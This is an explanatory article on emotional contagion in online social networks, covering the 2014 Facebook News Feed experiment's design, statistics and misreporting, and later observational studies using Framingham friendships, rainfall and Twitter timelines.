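# Contagion of negative emotion in online social networks: the 2014 Facebook experiment and the evidence since

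## What emotional contagion is and how it is measured in online posts

Emotional contagion occurs when exposure to an emotion that other people express moves a person's own emotion towards it. Psychologists developed the idea by considering people in the same room, who can see each other's faces and hear each other's voices. Since the late 2000s, researchers have also looked for contagion among users of online platforms, who often see only each other's words. The best-known study is an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Researchers still disagree about whether that experiment and later studies detected emotion passing between people or only something that resembles it. Much of the disagreement is about how to define and measure contagion.

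### The face-to-face account

The usual definition of emotional contagion comes from the psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson. In 1994 they described it as a tendency to automatically mimic another person's face, voice, posture and movements and, "consequently, to converge emotionally" (restated in Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues, 2014, *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion*). On their account, a person first copies an expression, often too faintly for anyone to notice. Feedback from the person's own muscles and voice then produces a weak version of the other's emotion.

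Laboratory evidence supports the first two steps. Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson (2013), in *Emotional Contagion as a Precursor to Collective Emotions*, describe a study that recorded Japanese students' facial muscles as they looked at happy and angry faces. Happy faces activated the cheek muscles and angry faces the brow muscles, and moving faces had a stronger effect than still ones. To test feedback, Hatfield's own team told volunteers that a telephone company was checking its equipment and asked them to reproduce a recorded sound into a receiver. Some copied merry laughter, others sobbing or low growls, and their emotions shifted to match the sounds they made.

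The caught emotion is faint, a "pale reflection" that stronger emotions easily override. Someone facing a furious mugger may share the fury for an instant before terror takes over. Hatfield and colleagues, who use that phrase, acknowledge that theorists disagree about whether feedback is essential to contagion or only a small part of it, and about whether a copied scowl produces anger specifically or just a general unpleasant feeling.

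### Why text looked like a poor channel

If emotional contagion depends on mimicking faces and voices, written posts should transmit little of it, because they contain neither. In a 1992 experiment by Hsee, Hatfield and Chemtob, summarised by Hatfield and colleagues, people's judgements of what another person felt depended heavily on what that person claimed to feel, but their own emotions responded more to non-verbal cues. The sociologist Karl Vachuska (2022) argues in *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* that in-person mechanisms dominate, so theory gives little reason to expect substantial contagion online.

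*Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation* describes another possible mechanism besides mimicry, called social appraisal, in which people treat others' emotions as information about the situation. A reader whose friends are all furious about a fare rise may conclude that the rise is outrageous and become angry too, without seeing anyone's face. Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher then at Cornell University who later co-authored the Facebook experiment, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2008) that words can clearly express emotion, since people read novels and Shakespeare.

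Hancock, Gee and colleagues tested for emotional contagion in *I'm Sad You're Sad* (2008) by having 44 same-sex pairs of students talk by instant messenger for fifteen minutes from separate rooms. In 23 of the pairs, one student had just watched the scene from *Sophie's Choice* in which a mother has to give up one of her children to the Nazis. That student then listened to sad music and worked on difficult or impossible anagrams during the chat. The partner had seen only a neutral clip. Afterwards, these partners rated their own mood at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, against 5.62 for partners in the neutral condition.

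The researchers presented this as the first demonstration of emotional contagion through text, but they could not identify how the emotion spread. Partners tended to feel worse when the saddened student used more sad or anxious words, but the correlations were weak (about −0.2) and, with so few pairs, could have been chance. Kramer and colleagues later raised a problem with using conversation to test for contagion. Talking to an unhappy person is unpleasant in itself, so the partner's mood may have dropped because of the interaction rather than the emotion on display. The set-up also favoured contagion. Closeness and attention strengthen it, so the instructions had students look for something in common with their partner and discuss something that was worrying them, neither of which people do when they scroll past a friend's post.

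### Five look-alikes

Suppose a woman reads three angry posts by friends about a rail strike and posts an angry message herself that evening. Contagion would mean that reading the posts made her angry or angrier. At least five other processes could be at work, and four of them could produce the same message.

Friends may express similar emotions because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Short-tempered people, for example, may befriend each other, and their posts would then be alike even if they never read each other's. *Multilevel Emotion Transfer on YouTube* (2019) is an attempt to study homophily and contagion together, in 2,083 video blogs and their comments, by separating the emotion of a single video from the usual emotional tone of its channel. Gloomy comments on a channel that is always gloomy may only mean that gloomy viewers chose it, but a change in the comments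 from one video to the next is harder to explain by who is in the audience.

Alternatively, the strike itself may have made everyone angry. A shared environment, meaning events that affect connected people at the same time, will align their emotions even if none of them reads the others' posts. The order of the messages can't rule this out, because the strike came before all of them. Vachuska recounts an older dispute over the same problem. Christakis and Fowler had argued that obesity spreads through social networks, citing evidence that a person's weight gain followed that of friends, siblings and spouses. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher then found that environmental factors could entirely explain the apparent contagion.

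The woman may also have borrowed her friends' language. After reading "disgrace" three times, she might use the word about her own journey even though her mood has not changed. In *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define mimicry as copying a behaviour without any change of emotion, and they include contagious yawning. Mimicry is a greater concern online than face to face, because the behaviour a reader might copy, the choice of words, is also what researchers usually measure.

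Sympathy also differs from contagion. Perhaps one friend was stranded overnight, and the woman is upset on that friend's behalf. The post caused a real emotion in her, but that emotion is about the friend, and she has to notice the friend's distress to feel it. Liu and colleagues point out that contagion does not require awareness of the other person's emotion. In principle the feelings differ too, since sympathy for an angry friend may be closer to concern than to anger. A measure that records only valence (whether an emotion is positive or negative) counts both as negative.

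Social comparison has the opposite effect to contagion. People measure their own lives against what they see of others', so a friend's terrible commute can make an ordinary day at home feel good, and a friend's holiday photographs can make it feel dull. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that reading about other people's happiness on social networks may be depressing. Comparison therefore cannot explain the woman's angry message, but it can hide contagion. If some readers move towards their friends' emotions and others move away, the average change may be near zero even though many individuals have changed.

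Randomly assigning who sees angry posts accounts for homophily and the shared environment, because people in both groups are then equally likely to have similar friends or to be affected by the same strike. It cannot distinguish emotional contagion from borrowed words or sympathy, because exposure causes those too. To rule out borrowed words, researchers need evidence of emotion other than the words in posts.

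### Expressed and felt emotion

Expressed emotion is the emotion a post appears to convey, as scored by software or human judges. Felt emotion is what a person feels, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Hancock and colleagues measured both in their chat experiment by counting emotional words in the messages and giving the students questionnaires. These included a standard list of ten positive and ten negative terms, such as "excited" and "irritable", to rate from 1 to 5. Studies of large platforms have mostly relied on expressed emotion alone because millions of posts already exist.

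What people post doesn't always reflect how they feel. The woman in the example may have been in a good mood when she wrote her message, and complained about trains because her friends do. Another reader of the same three posts may have been furious all evening and written nothing, so a study of posts would miss that anger. Vachuska, who used tweets to estimate the mood of seven cities in Virginia, admits that tweets may be poor proxies for what individuals feel, though he thinks the relationship holds in aggregate.

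### How LIWC scores a post

Much of this research, including the 2014 experiment, measures expressed emotion with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that compares a text, one word at a time, with fixed word lists and reports the share of all words that fall in each category. The 2007 version has 406 entries for positive emotion, among them "love", "nice" and "sweet", and 499 for negative emotion, among them "hurt", "hate" and "annoyed". Three judges rated the candidate words for each emotion list, and two of the three had to agree for a word to stay (Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues, 2007, *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*).

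Here are two invented posts of ten words each, with the scores that those lists give them.

| Post | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | How a person would read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate this bus and everyone on it is annoyed." | 0% | 20% ("hate", "annoyed") | Negative |
| "Nice, no train again. I love standing in the rain." | 20% ("nice", "love") | 0% | Negative |

The program scores the first post correctly, but it scores the second, which is sarcastic, as strongly positive. It counts the "no" in a separate category for negations, which doesn't change the positive score. For the same reason, it scores "this is not nice" as 25% positive.

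Kramer and colleagues used the word counts in two ways. They classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant list, so "love the band, hate the venue" would count as both. For users' own posts, they calculated the percentage of emotional words in everything each person wrote that week.

Pooling text in this way is the main defence of the method. LIWC's *How It Works*, a page by the program's makers, describes it as "a relatively crude instrument" and gives the example of "mad", which counts as anger even in "he's mad for her". The makers argue that a happy writer will generally use several other positive words and few angry ones, so the total still comes out right. They advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, which includes many social media posts. Combining posts reduces random errors, but not errors that all lean the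 same way, as they would if people were more sarcastic on bad days.

LIWC scores agree only modestly with human readers' ratings. Pennebaker and colleagues report correlations between the two of 0.41 for positive emotion, 0.31 for negative emotion and 0.07 for sadness, from a 1996 study in which 72 students wrote essays. They call the scales and the ratings "highly correlated", but a correlation of 0.41 means that the two measures share about 17% of their variation, and 0.07 is close to no correlation. The judges rated the emotion expressed in the essays, so the study does not show how well LIWC scores match what the students felt.

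### Feeds and effect sizes

On a large platform, a user's friends post more than the user can read, so software called a ranking algorithm selects which posts to show in the user's feed. It predicts which posts the user will find most relevant and engaging, and orders them accordingly. Facebook's ranked feed is called the News Feed. By altering it, the company can change how much emotional content users see without changing what their friends have written.

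Researchers often measure the size of such a change with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individuals typically lie from their group's average). In the chat experiment, the partners' average moods were 5.62 and 4.86, a difference of 0.76, and the standard deviation across the two groups was about 1.04, which gives a d of 0.73. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

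If moods follow a bell curve, a d of 0.73 means that a randomly chosen partner from the neutral group would report a better mood than one from the sad group about 70% of the time. The figure would be 56% for a d of 0.2 and 50% if there were no effect. The estimate from the chat experiment is very imprecise, because data from 44 pairs are compatible with a d anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

Studying more people makes an effect easier to detect but does not make Cohen's d larger. With 44 pairs, an effect has to be fairly big to stand out from chance, but with hundreds of thousands of users, a d far below 0.2 easily does, so a statistically significant effect can still be tiny. A crude measure also lowers d, because it adds noise that widens the standard deviation. A small d in word counts could therefore come from a small change in emotion or from a larger one that the word counts mostly missed.

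## The 2014 Facebook experiment

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the News Feeds of randomly chosen users and counted the emotional words those users wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results almost two and a half years later in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, ran the experiment and analysed the data. Jamie Guillory was a graduate student of Hancock's at Cornell at the time.

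The experiment had a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one. Facebook constantly tests its ranking algorithm, and Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as one of these tests, meant to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. Kramer gave two more reasons in a Facebook post of June 2014, which SmartCompany, an Australian business site, printed in full. He said that many people worried that friends' happy posts left users feeling negative or left out, and that Facebook was concerned that friends' negativity might put people off visiting the site. He admitted that the paper had not made these motives clear.

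### Leaving posts out of the feed

The 689,003 users all viewed Facebook in English. The researchers selected them by user ID number, which also determined how heavily the software altered each feed. They built LIWC into the software that filters the News Feed so the software could classify posts without anyone reading them.

Each time a user loaded the feed, the software omitted each post of the targeted valence with a fixed probability, between 10% and 90% depending on the user. A post omitted from one load could therefore appear in a later one. Suppose a friend's cheerful post would normally have appeared on three loads. If the software made a new random choice each time, a user at 10% had a 0.1% chance of missing it on all three, while a user at 90% had a 73% chance. Omitted posts remained on the friend's own page, and the experiment did not affect direct messages.

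These omissions were in addition to the ranking algorithm's usual filtering. According to company figures cited in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014), the algorithm picked about 300 items out of an average of 1,500.

In his Facebook post, Kramer said that the team had only "very minimally" lowered the priority of "a small percentage of content". That is a fair description for users with the lowest chance of losing each post, but not for those with the highest. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so a user with a 90% chance of losing each positive post would have missed about 42% of all posts in a typical load of the feed. Galen Panger, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that the paper gives neither the average share of posts removed nor its distribution. If the probabilities were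 spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the average user would have lost about 23% of the feed when the software targeted positive posts and about 11% when it targeted negative ones.

### Two experiments, two controls

The researchers ran two experiments at the same time. The software cut positive posts in one and negative posts in the other. Each experiment had its own control group. In each of the four groups, about 155,000 people posted at least once during the week.

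The control groups also lost posts from their feeds, but at random, regardless of emotional content. Removing posts changes a feed in ways unrelated to emotion. Users hear less from some of their friends, for example, and posts from further down move up, and either change might affect what they write. A comparison with untouched feeds would not have separated these possible effects from the effect of emotional content. As the sociologist Matthew Salganik explains in *Build ethics into your design*, part of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, the right control group is not always one that receives no treatment.

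Each experiment needed its own control group because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones (46.8% of posts against 22.4%). A control user had to lose 4.68% of all posts to match a user who lost 10% of positive posts, but only 2.24% to match a user who lost 10% of negative posts.

In a feed of 1,000 posts, 468 of them positive, a user with a 50% chance of losing each positive post would lose about 234 posts, all positive. The matching control user would also lose about 234 posts, but only about 110 of them would be positive. Both feeds would shrink to about 766 posts, with about 234 positive posts left in the first and 358 in the second. The comparison measures the effect of that difference.

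The groups did not differ detectably in their use of emotional words in the week before the experiment (all P > 0.13), so the random assignment seems to have worked. Salganik suggests that the researchers could also have used that week's data to compare how much each person changed. In three other online experiments, a similar method roughly halved the variance of the estimates, so half as many participants might have been enough here.

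### Measuring what users wrote

The researchers analyzed each person's percentages of positive and negative words separately because the two were barely correlated (r = −0.04).

Judging by the degrees of freedom in the paper, the analysis covered 620,589 people. The other 68,000 or so participants presumably posted nothing during the week, so their reactions are unknown. Those who posted wrote over 3 million posts and 122 million words in total, or about five posts and 200 words per person.

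Every person counted equally before the weighting described below, however little they wrote. Someone whose only post was "So happy today" scored 33% for positive words and mattered as much as someone who wrote a thousand words. This explains why the average person's score for positive words was a little over 5%, although positive words made up only about 3.3% of the whole body of text. (The paper prints 3.6%, which does not match its own totals of 4 million positive words out of 122 million.)

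### The withdrawal effect

Removing either positive or negative posts from people's feeds made them write less. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. For someone who would have written 200 words, those are drops of about seven words and less than one word. Kramer and colleagues call this a withdrawal effect and present it as evidence that emotional content keeps people engaged. In *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, an article for The Atlantic, Meyer (2014) wrote that people with blander feeds "stop typing things into Facebook", which is a rather strong description of a 3% fall.

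The statistics behind this effect are hard to interpret. The researchers report z = −4.78 for the larger drop and z = −7.219 for the smaller one. A result is less likely to be chance when its z is further from zero. With groups of nearly equal size, one would expect the larger drop to have the z further from zero.

The researchers also used Poisson regression, a method for counts that assumes the variance equals the average. For an average of 200 words a week, that means a standard deviation of about 14, so nearly everyone would write between 170 and 230 words. Real users write anywhere from a few words to thousands. The paper does not mention correcting for this, and without a correction the method makes small differences look much more certain than they are. In groups of this size, chance could easily produce a drop of 0.3%, but probably not one of 3.3%.

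The withdrawal effect is also why the experiment measured percentages rather than counts. A user who would have written 200 words, about ten of them positive, writes 193 when positive posts are missing from the feed. Writing less removes about a third of a positive word even if the user's tone stays the same. The change in tone that the experiment found amounts to only about a fifth of a word, so a count of positive words would have mixed a small change in tone with a larger change in volume.

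### The weighted regression

To estimate the change in tone, the researchers used a weighted linear regression. Let y be the percentage of positive (or negative) words a person wrote, let T be 1 for people in the experimental group and 0 for their controls, and let w be the probability that the software omitted an emotional post from that person's feed. The regression finds the values of a and B that minimise

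Σ w (y − a − B × T)²

where the sum runs over everyone in that experiment. Because T takes only two values, B is the weighted average of the experimental group minus the weighted average of the control group. A user with a 90% omission rate counts nine times as much as a user with a 10% rate.

The weighting makes sense because a feed that barely changed provides little evidence about the effect of changing it. But it also means the results mostly describe people whose feeds were heavily altered. If the omission rates were evenly spread, their weighted average would be about 60%.

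If emotion was contagious, people who lost 90% of the targeted posts should have changed more than people who lost 10%. Kramer and colleagues could have used the range of rates to test this, but they do not report whether it happened.

### The four main results

The researchers' main prediction was that people would use fewer positive words when the software cut positive posts from their feeds, and fewer negative words when it cut negative posts. As a secondary test, they looked for cross-valence effects, in which cutting negative posts leads people to write more positively and cutting positive posts leads them to write more negatively. All four results went in the predicted direction.

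| Posts cut from the feed | Words measured | B, change against control (percentage points) | t | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | < 0.001 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.007 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | < 0.001 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | about 0.03 (printed as < 0.003) |

Here t is the change divided by its standard error, and P is the probability of a change at least that large in either direction if cutting emotional posts had no effect. The last P value in the paper looks like a misprint, because a t of 2.19 in a sample this large gives a P of about 0.03.

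Rich Morin reported in Pew Research Center's *Facebook’s experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) that when Facebook cut negative posts, users wrote about seven fewer negative words in every 10,000 and about six more positive ones. When it cut positive posts, they wrote about ten fewer positive words in every 10,000 and about four more negative ones. The largest Cohen's d was 0.02. Kramer summarized the result in his Facebook post as one fewer emotional word per thousand. That matches the fall in positive words when Facebook cut positive posts, but not the other three results.

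The two same-valence effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the cross-valence effects are less certain. For instance, the estimated rise of 0.06 in positive words has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.11, so the true rise could be close to zero.

### What the researchers concluded

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' expressed emotions "influence our own moods", although they measured only the words people posted and did not ask anyone how they felt. They described the result as the first experimental evidence of emotional contagion on a massive scale through social networks. They based their argument on several features of the experiment that earlier studies lacked.

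Users did not interact with the friends whose posts they saw or missed, so an unpleasant conversation cannot explain the results, as it could in the earlier chat experiment. This part of the argument is strong because the software changed what users saw in the feed but not their direct messages. Posts in the News Feed are not addressed to anyone in particular, so the researchers compare reading them to overhearing. Missing friends' emotional posts was enough to change what users wrote.

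They also claim that the effect occurred in the complete absence of non-verbal cues, which would mean that text alone is enough for contagion. The design cannot establish this, because the News Feed carried photographs as well as text and the researchers do not say that they excluded posts with pictures. If the software dropped a post because its caption included the word "love", any smiling faces in the photograph presumably disappeared too.

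The researchers accept that copying friends' vocabulary may explain part of the same-valence effects, since people who see fewer negative words have fewer to copy. They argue that copying cannot explain the cross-valence effects, because having fewer negative words to copy would not lead people to write more positive ones. Using percentages does not explain those effects either. If people drop some positive words, the negative words they keep become a larger share of the total, but only by about 0.002 percentage points, far less than the 0.04 the researchers found.

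Panger is not persuaded by the argument against mimicry. He notes that the researchers treat positive and negative emotion as largely independent, and if so, there is no obvious reason why seeing less of one should produce more of the other. The researchers do not say what causes these cross-valence effects. Panger suspects they occur because removing positive posts makes negative posts a larger share of the feed. The argument against mimicry also depends on the two least certain results in the table.

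Users may instead have been reacting to the news in their friends' posts. A post about a death in the family tells friends what happened as well as how the writer feels, and they may be sad about the death itself. Kramer and colleagues reason that people generally respond more strongly to bad news than to good, so if news explained the results, cutting negative posts should have had a larger effect than cutting positive ones. They compared the effects as correlations and found no significant difference (z = −0.36, P = 0.72).

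This comparison is weaker than the sample size suggests. The correlations for the same-valence effects are about 0.01, and even with this many people, one effect would have to be about 50% larger than the other for the difference to be significant. At any given omission rate, the researchers also removed about twice as many posts when they cut positive posts as when they cut negative ones. If the effects were about equal, each missing negative post may have had roughly twice the influence of each missing positive one. That would be a negativity bias, and the researchers' argument depends on the absence of such a bias.

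Their last argument is against social comparison, the idea that other people's happiness makes users feel worse about their own lives. If it did, users who saw fewer positive posts should have felt better, but they wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. Hancock stressed this result in Cornell's announcement of the study, *'Emotional contagion' sweeps Facebook* (Segelken and Shackford, 2014), and Kramer called it the opposite of the conventional wisdom.

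The result is evidence against the idea that friends' good news makes the average user write more negatively. Some users may still have reacted that way while a larger number reacted in the opposite direction. *Bit by Bit* points out that the researchers did not analyse which users the experiment affected most, although Facebook had plenty of information about them. The average also cannot show whether people who posted cheerfully were privately envious.

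The researchers acknowledged that the effects were small. They argued that the effects still mattered because so many people use Facebook that even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

### What news reports got wrong

Facebook removed posts from users' feeds but never added negative ones, and every post users saw was already eligible to appear there. Many journalists described the experiment differently. In Fortune's *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users’ emotions*, Lorenzetti (2014) wrote that the algorithm showed posts "with only positive or negative emotions". TechRadar's *Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg apologizes for playing with our News Feeds* said the company had tested the effect of "showing more depressing or more positive stories". *Cornell Professor Involved in Facebook Study Affecting 700,000 Unknowing Users* (2014),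 in Hancock's campus newspaper, The Cornell Daily Sun, reported that Facebook had deliberately shown users happier or sadder content than normal. Meyer wrote that some people saw content "sadder than average".

Meyer's wording is partly true, because a feed with fewer positive posts can be gloomier on balance. But a reader would naturally take it to mean that Facebook had looked for sad posts to show people. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni published *In defense of Facebook* (2014) within days of the first reports to correct that impression. He complained that critics were assuming the company had inserted content designed to produce particular emotions.

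The experiment found that people wrote slightly less negatively when they saw fewer negative posts than usual. No group saw extra negative posts. The conclusion that seeing many more would make people more negative therefore depends on two assumptions: that adding posts has the reverse effect of removing them, and that the effect keeps growing as the number of posts rises well above what people normally see.

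Even writers who understood that Facebook had only removed posts misunderstood the control groups. Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious* correctly reported the removals but described 4.7% and 2.2% as the shares of positive and negative posts that Facebook cut. These figures were the shares of all posts that Facebook withheld at random from control users at the lowest omission rate. Yarkoni called the control condition "unmodified", and Pew Research Center also reported that Facebook had not manipulated the control group's feeds.

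## The case that negative emotion passes between users: evidence from friendships, weather and timelines

Few researchers can alter a platform's feed as Facebook did in January 2012, so most have looked for contagion in existing records of friendships, the weather in different cities, and the posts that appeared in people's timelines before they wrote their own. Several of these studies cover much longer periods than Facebook's one-week experiment, and some separate anger from sadness. Without random assignment, though, researchers need another way to rule out homophily and shared environment.

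### Happiness among friends in Framingham

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 to find the causes of heart disease. Participants named their relatives and at least one close friend so that staff could trace anyone who moved away. Many of those relatives and friends were also participants. *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) used these records to map the ties of 4,739 people between 1983 and 2003. At three examinations, participants reported how often in the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt hopeful and felt they were as good as other people.

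Happy people clustered together. A person was 15.3% more likely to be happy if a direct contact was happy, 9.8% if a contact's contact was, and 5.6% if someone one step further away was. To separate contagion from homophily, the researchers adjusted for how happy both people had been at the previous examination. When a friend who lived within a mile became happy, the person's chance of being happy rose by 25% (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%).

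Fowler and Christakis's main argument against a shared environment used the direction of friendships. If two nearby friends had named each other, one becoming happy raised the other's probability of being happy by 63% (12% to 148%). If only the friend had named the person, the rise was 12%, which could be chance (−13% to 47%). A factory closure would affect both people regardless of who named whom, so the two researchers reasoned that direction should matter only if something passed between the friends. But the intervals are wide, so if the two estimates are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

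*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) describes a deeper problem with the argument. Suppose Ann and Ben became friends partly because both are resilient, a trait nobody measured. Ben's happiness at the last examination suggests that he is resilient, which makes it more likely that Ann is resilient too, and therefore that she is happy now. Ben's past happiness thus helps to predict Ann's present happiness even if no emotion passed between them. Adjusting for Ann's own past happiness does not solve the problem, because a single questionnaire captures her resilience only partly.

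Shalizi and Thomas then simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody. People tended to befriend others with a similar hidden trait and to name friends closer to the middle of its range. The simulation still produced different correlations in the two directions of a one-sided friendship, the pattern Fowler and Christakis had taken as a sign of influence. Data of this kind therefore cannot settle whether happiness spreads unless researchers measure the traits behind friendships or make strong assumptions about them.

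Other critics applied the same kind of analysis to things people don't catch from each other. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (2008), Cohen-Cole and Fletcher used survey data on between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents and their friends. For each extra inch of a friend's height, an adolescent was about a fifth of an inch taller. Acne and headaches also seemed to spread, although the confidence intervals for both were consistent with no effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the adolescents' surroundings, all three associations shrank and none was statistically significant. The height result alone shows that the method can find contagion where there is none, so it can make the same error with happiness.

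In *Social network dependence and the replication crisis*, the biostatistician Betsy Ogburn (2022) raised a different objection. Standard tests assume that participants are independent. When participants are socially connected, the tests overstate the certainty of results and can show associations that don't exist. Ogburn found striking evidence of this dependence in Framingham papers. The interval for nearby friends starts at 1%, so widening it even slightly to account for dependence would make it include zero.

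Even if Fowler and Christakis were right about happiness in Framingham, their result would be weak evidence about negative emotion online. They classed a person as happy only if that person gave the best possible answer to all four questions, so an "unhappy" contact might have been hopeful on four days of the week instead of five. They also found no significant effect from friends who lived more than a mile away. If happiness spreads only between people who live that close, posts should transmit little of it.

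Studies of adolescents measured low mood more directly. *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks* (Hill, Griffiths and House, 2015) found that healthy mood spread among friends but depression did not. Having enough friends in a healthy mood could halve the chance of developing depression over 6 to 12 months. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2017) examined components of mood such as tiredness, sleep and appetite, and found that adolescents with more friends in a worse mood were more likely to get worse on most of them. Low mood may therefore spread without causing depression in friends, though hidden similarities between friends could also produce this pattern.

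### Rain in one city, posts in another

To avoid mistaking homophily for contagion, researchers need something that changes one person's emotion but is unrelated to how that person chose friends. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain. The team, which included Fowler, Christakis and Facebook's Adam Kramer, analysed posts by English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest US cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012.

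Suppose a woman in Phoenix, where it is dry, has friends in Seattle who post more negatively when it rains there. If she also posts more negatively on those days, homophily is a poor explanation, because she did not choose her friends based on that day's rain. Her mood cannot cause the rain, and her own weather cannot explain the pattern either. Economists call a variable like rain an instrument because it changes the supposed cause, here the friends' posts, from outside, much as an experimenter would.

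The calculation has two stages. Coviello and colleagues first estimated how rain changed the posts of the people it fell on. An average rainy day raised the number of negative posts by 1.16% (95% confidence interval 0.78% to 1.55%) and lowered the number of positive ones by 1.19% (0.78% to 1.60%), with LIWC deciding which posts were which. They then took only the part of friends' emotion that rain predicted and tested whether it predicted posts in cities that were dry that day. In simplified form, the result is a ratio:

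contagion = rain-related change in dry friends' posts ÷ rain-related change in rained-on users' posts

The researchers also adjusted for each city's usual level of emotion and for each day's level across all cities, so neither a gloomy city nor a holiday weekend could create the effect.

Coviello and colleagues estimated that each extra negative post led friends to write a total of 1.29 more negative posts (1.19 to 1.38), and each extra positive post led to 1.75 more positive ones (1.51 to 1.99). An extra negative post also reduced friends' positive posts by 1.26. They estimated that a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 more negative posts in the city (1,100 to 2,100) and about 700 more by friends elsewhere (600 to 800). The ratio of 700 to 1,500 is well below 1.29 because the 700 excludes posts by New Yorkers' friends inside the city.

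Two checks support the result. The researchers ran a placebo test of whether tomorrow's rain in one city, such as Seattle, appeared to affect today's posts in a connected city, such as Phoenix. They found no significant effect, though one might have appeared if the method were picking up some slow-moving similarity between the cities. Adjusting for the number of weather-related posts, in case friends were just joining in a conversation about the weather, also barely changed the estimates.

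The ratio of 1.29 is a total across all of a user's friends, so the effect on each friend is small. If a user had 200 friends, for example, one extra negative post would lead to about 0.0065 extra negative posts per friend (1.29 ÷ 200), or one for every 155 friends.

The total is harder to believe if the effect repeats at each step. One negative post would lead to 1.29 more, those would lead to 1.66, and the tenth wave would contain about 13. The waves would keep growing until they ran short of new people to affect, so a rainy day in New York would eventually spread negative posts across the whole network. This plainly does not happen on Facebook. Perhaps people react to friends who are having a bad day but not to the friends of those friends. The estimate may already include several steps, since the researchers compared whole days and users can respond to each other many times in a day.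 The estimate may also be too high.

There is good reason to suspect that the ratio of 1.29 is too high. The researchers' equation divides each friend's influence by the number of friends a person has, so the ratio means that if all of someone's friends became one percentage point more negative, that person would become 1.29 points more negative. If the ratio is taken literally, rain on all of a person's friends would raise that person's negative posts by about 1.5% (1.16% × 1.29), more than the 1.16% rise from rain on the person directly. In the face-to-face account of contagion, though, a caught emotion is weaker than the original.

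The 2014 experiment found a much smaller effect than the rain study. Some users lost up to 90% of the negative posts their feeds would have shown, yet users wrote an estimated seven fewer negative words per 10,000. If people followed their friends as closely as the rain study implies, those users should have stopped writing most of their own negative posts. The comparison is rough because one study counted words and the other counted posts, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

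Influence outside the News Feed could account for some of this effect. The method assumes that rain in Seattle affects the woman in Phoenix only through the emotion in her friends' posts, but her friends may also phone her to complain, or cancel a visit. Because rain changes people's own posts by only about 1%, even a small influence of this kind would change the estimate substantially. If rain raised negative posts by friends in dry cities by 0.3% through phone calls, that alone would add about 0.26 to the ratio.

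Minor, Moro and Obradovich (2025), in *Worse Weather Amplifies Social Media Activity*, found another way that rain might affect friends' posts without passing on emotion. They reanalysed the Facebook posts from the rain study together with 1.1 billion tweets and found that people post more in bad weather. On days colder than −5 °C with 1.5 to 2 cm of rain or snow, activity rose by 35%. A user in Phoenix with friends in Seattle would therefore see more posts of every kind when it rained there, perhaps from people who would normally be outdoors. Extra volume alone would not make a larger share of her own posts negative, which is what Coviello and colleagues measured, but a different mix of authors or longer exchanges with them might.

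The rain study remains the best non-experimental evidence that something emotional passes between connected people in different places. It is much weaker evidence of the effect's strength or of whether the effect spreads through posts.

### What appeared in the timeline first

*Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) looked at individual timelines instead of whole cities. The researchers tracked a random sample of 3,800 Twitter users for a week in September 2014. For each tweet a user wrote, they collected everything posted in the previous hour by the accounts that user followed. SentiStrength, a program for scoring short informal texts, then classed each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. In earlier tests on MySpace, it had detected negative emotion with 72.8% accuracy and positive emotion with 60.6%.

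Before users wrote a negative tweet, 21.63% of the tweets in their timelines were negative, compared with a baseline of 17.29%. Before they wrote a positive tweet, 38.94% were positive, compared with a baseline of 34.44%. Before a neutral tweet, the timeline almost matched the baseline.

Ferrara and Yang built the baseline by pooling the tweets from everyone's timelines and drawing from the pool at random, giving each tweet an artificial timeline as long as its real one. This breaks the link between what users saw and what they wrote next, but it also removes the lasting differences between users, so the comparison does not control for homophily.

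An excess larger than the 4.34 points that Ferrara and Yang found could arise without contagion. In a hypothetical population, there are two equally large groups of users who never influence anyone. Gloomy users follow gloomy accounts, so 30% of the tweets they see are negative, as are 40% of the tweets they write. For cheerful users, both figures are 10%. The pooled baseline is 20%, the average of what the two groups see. But gloomy users write 80% of the negative tweets, so the average timeline before a negative tweet is (80% × 30%) + (20% × 10%), or 26% negative, which is six points above the baseline.

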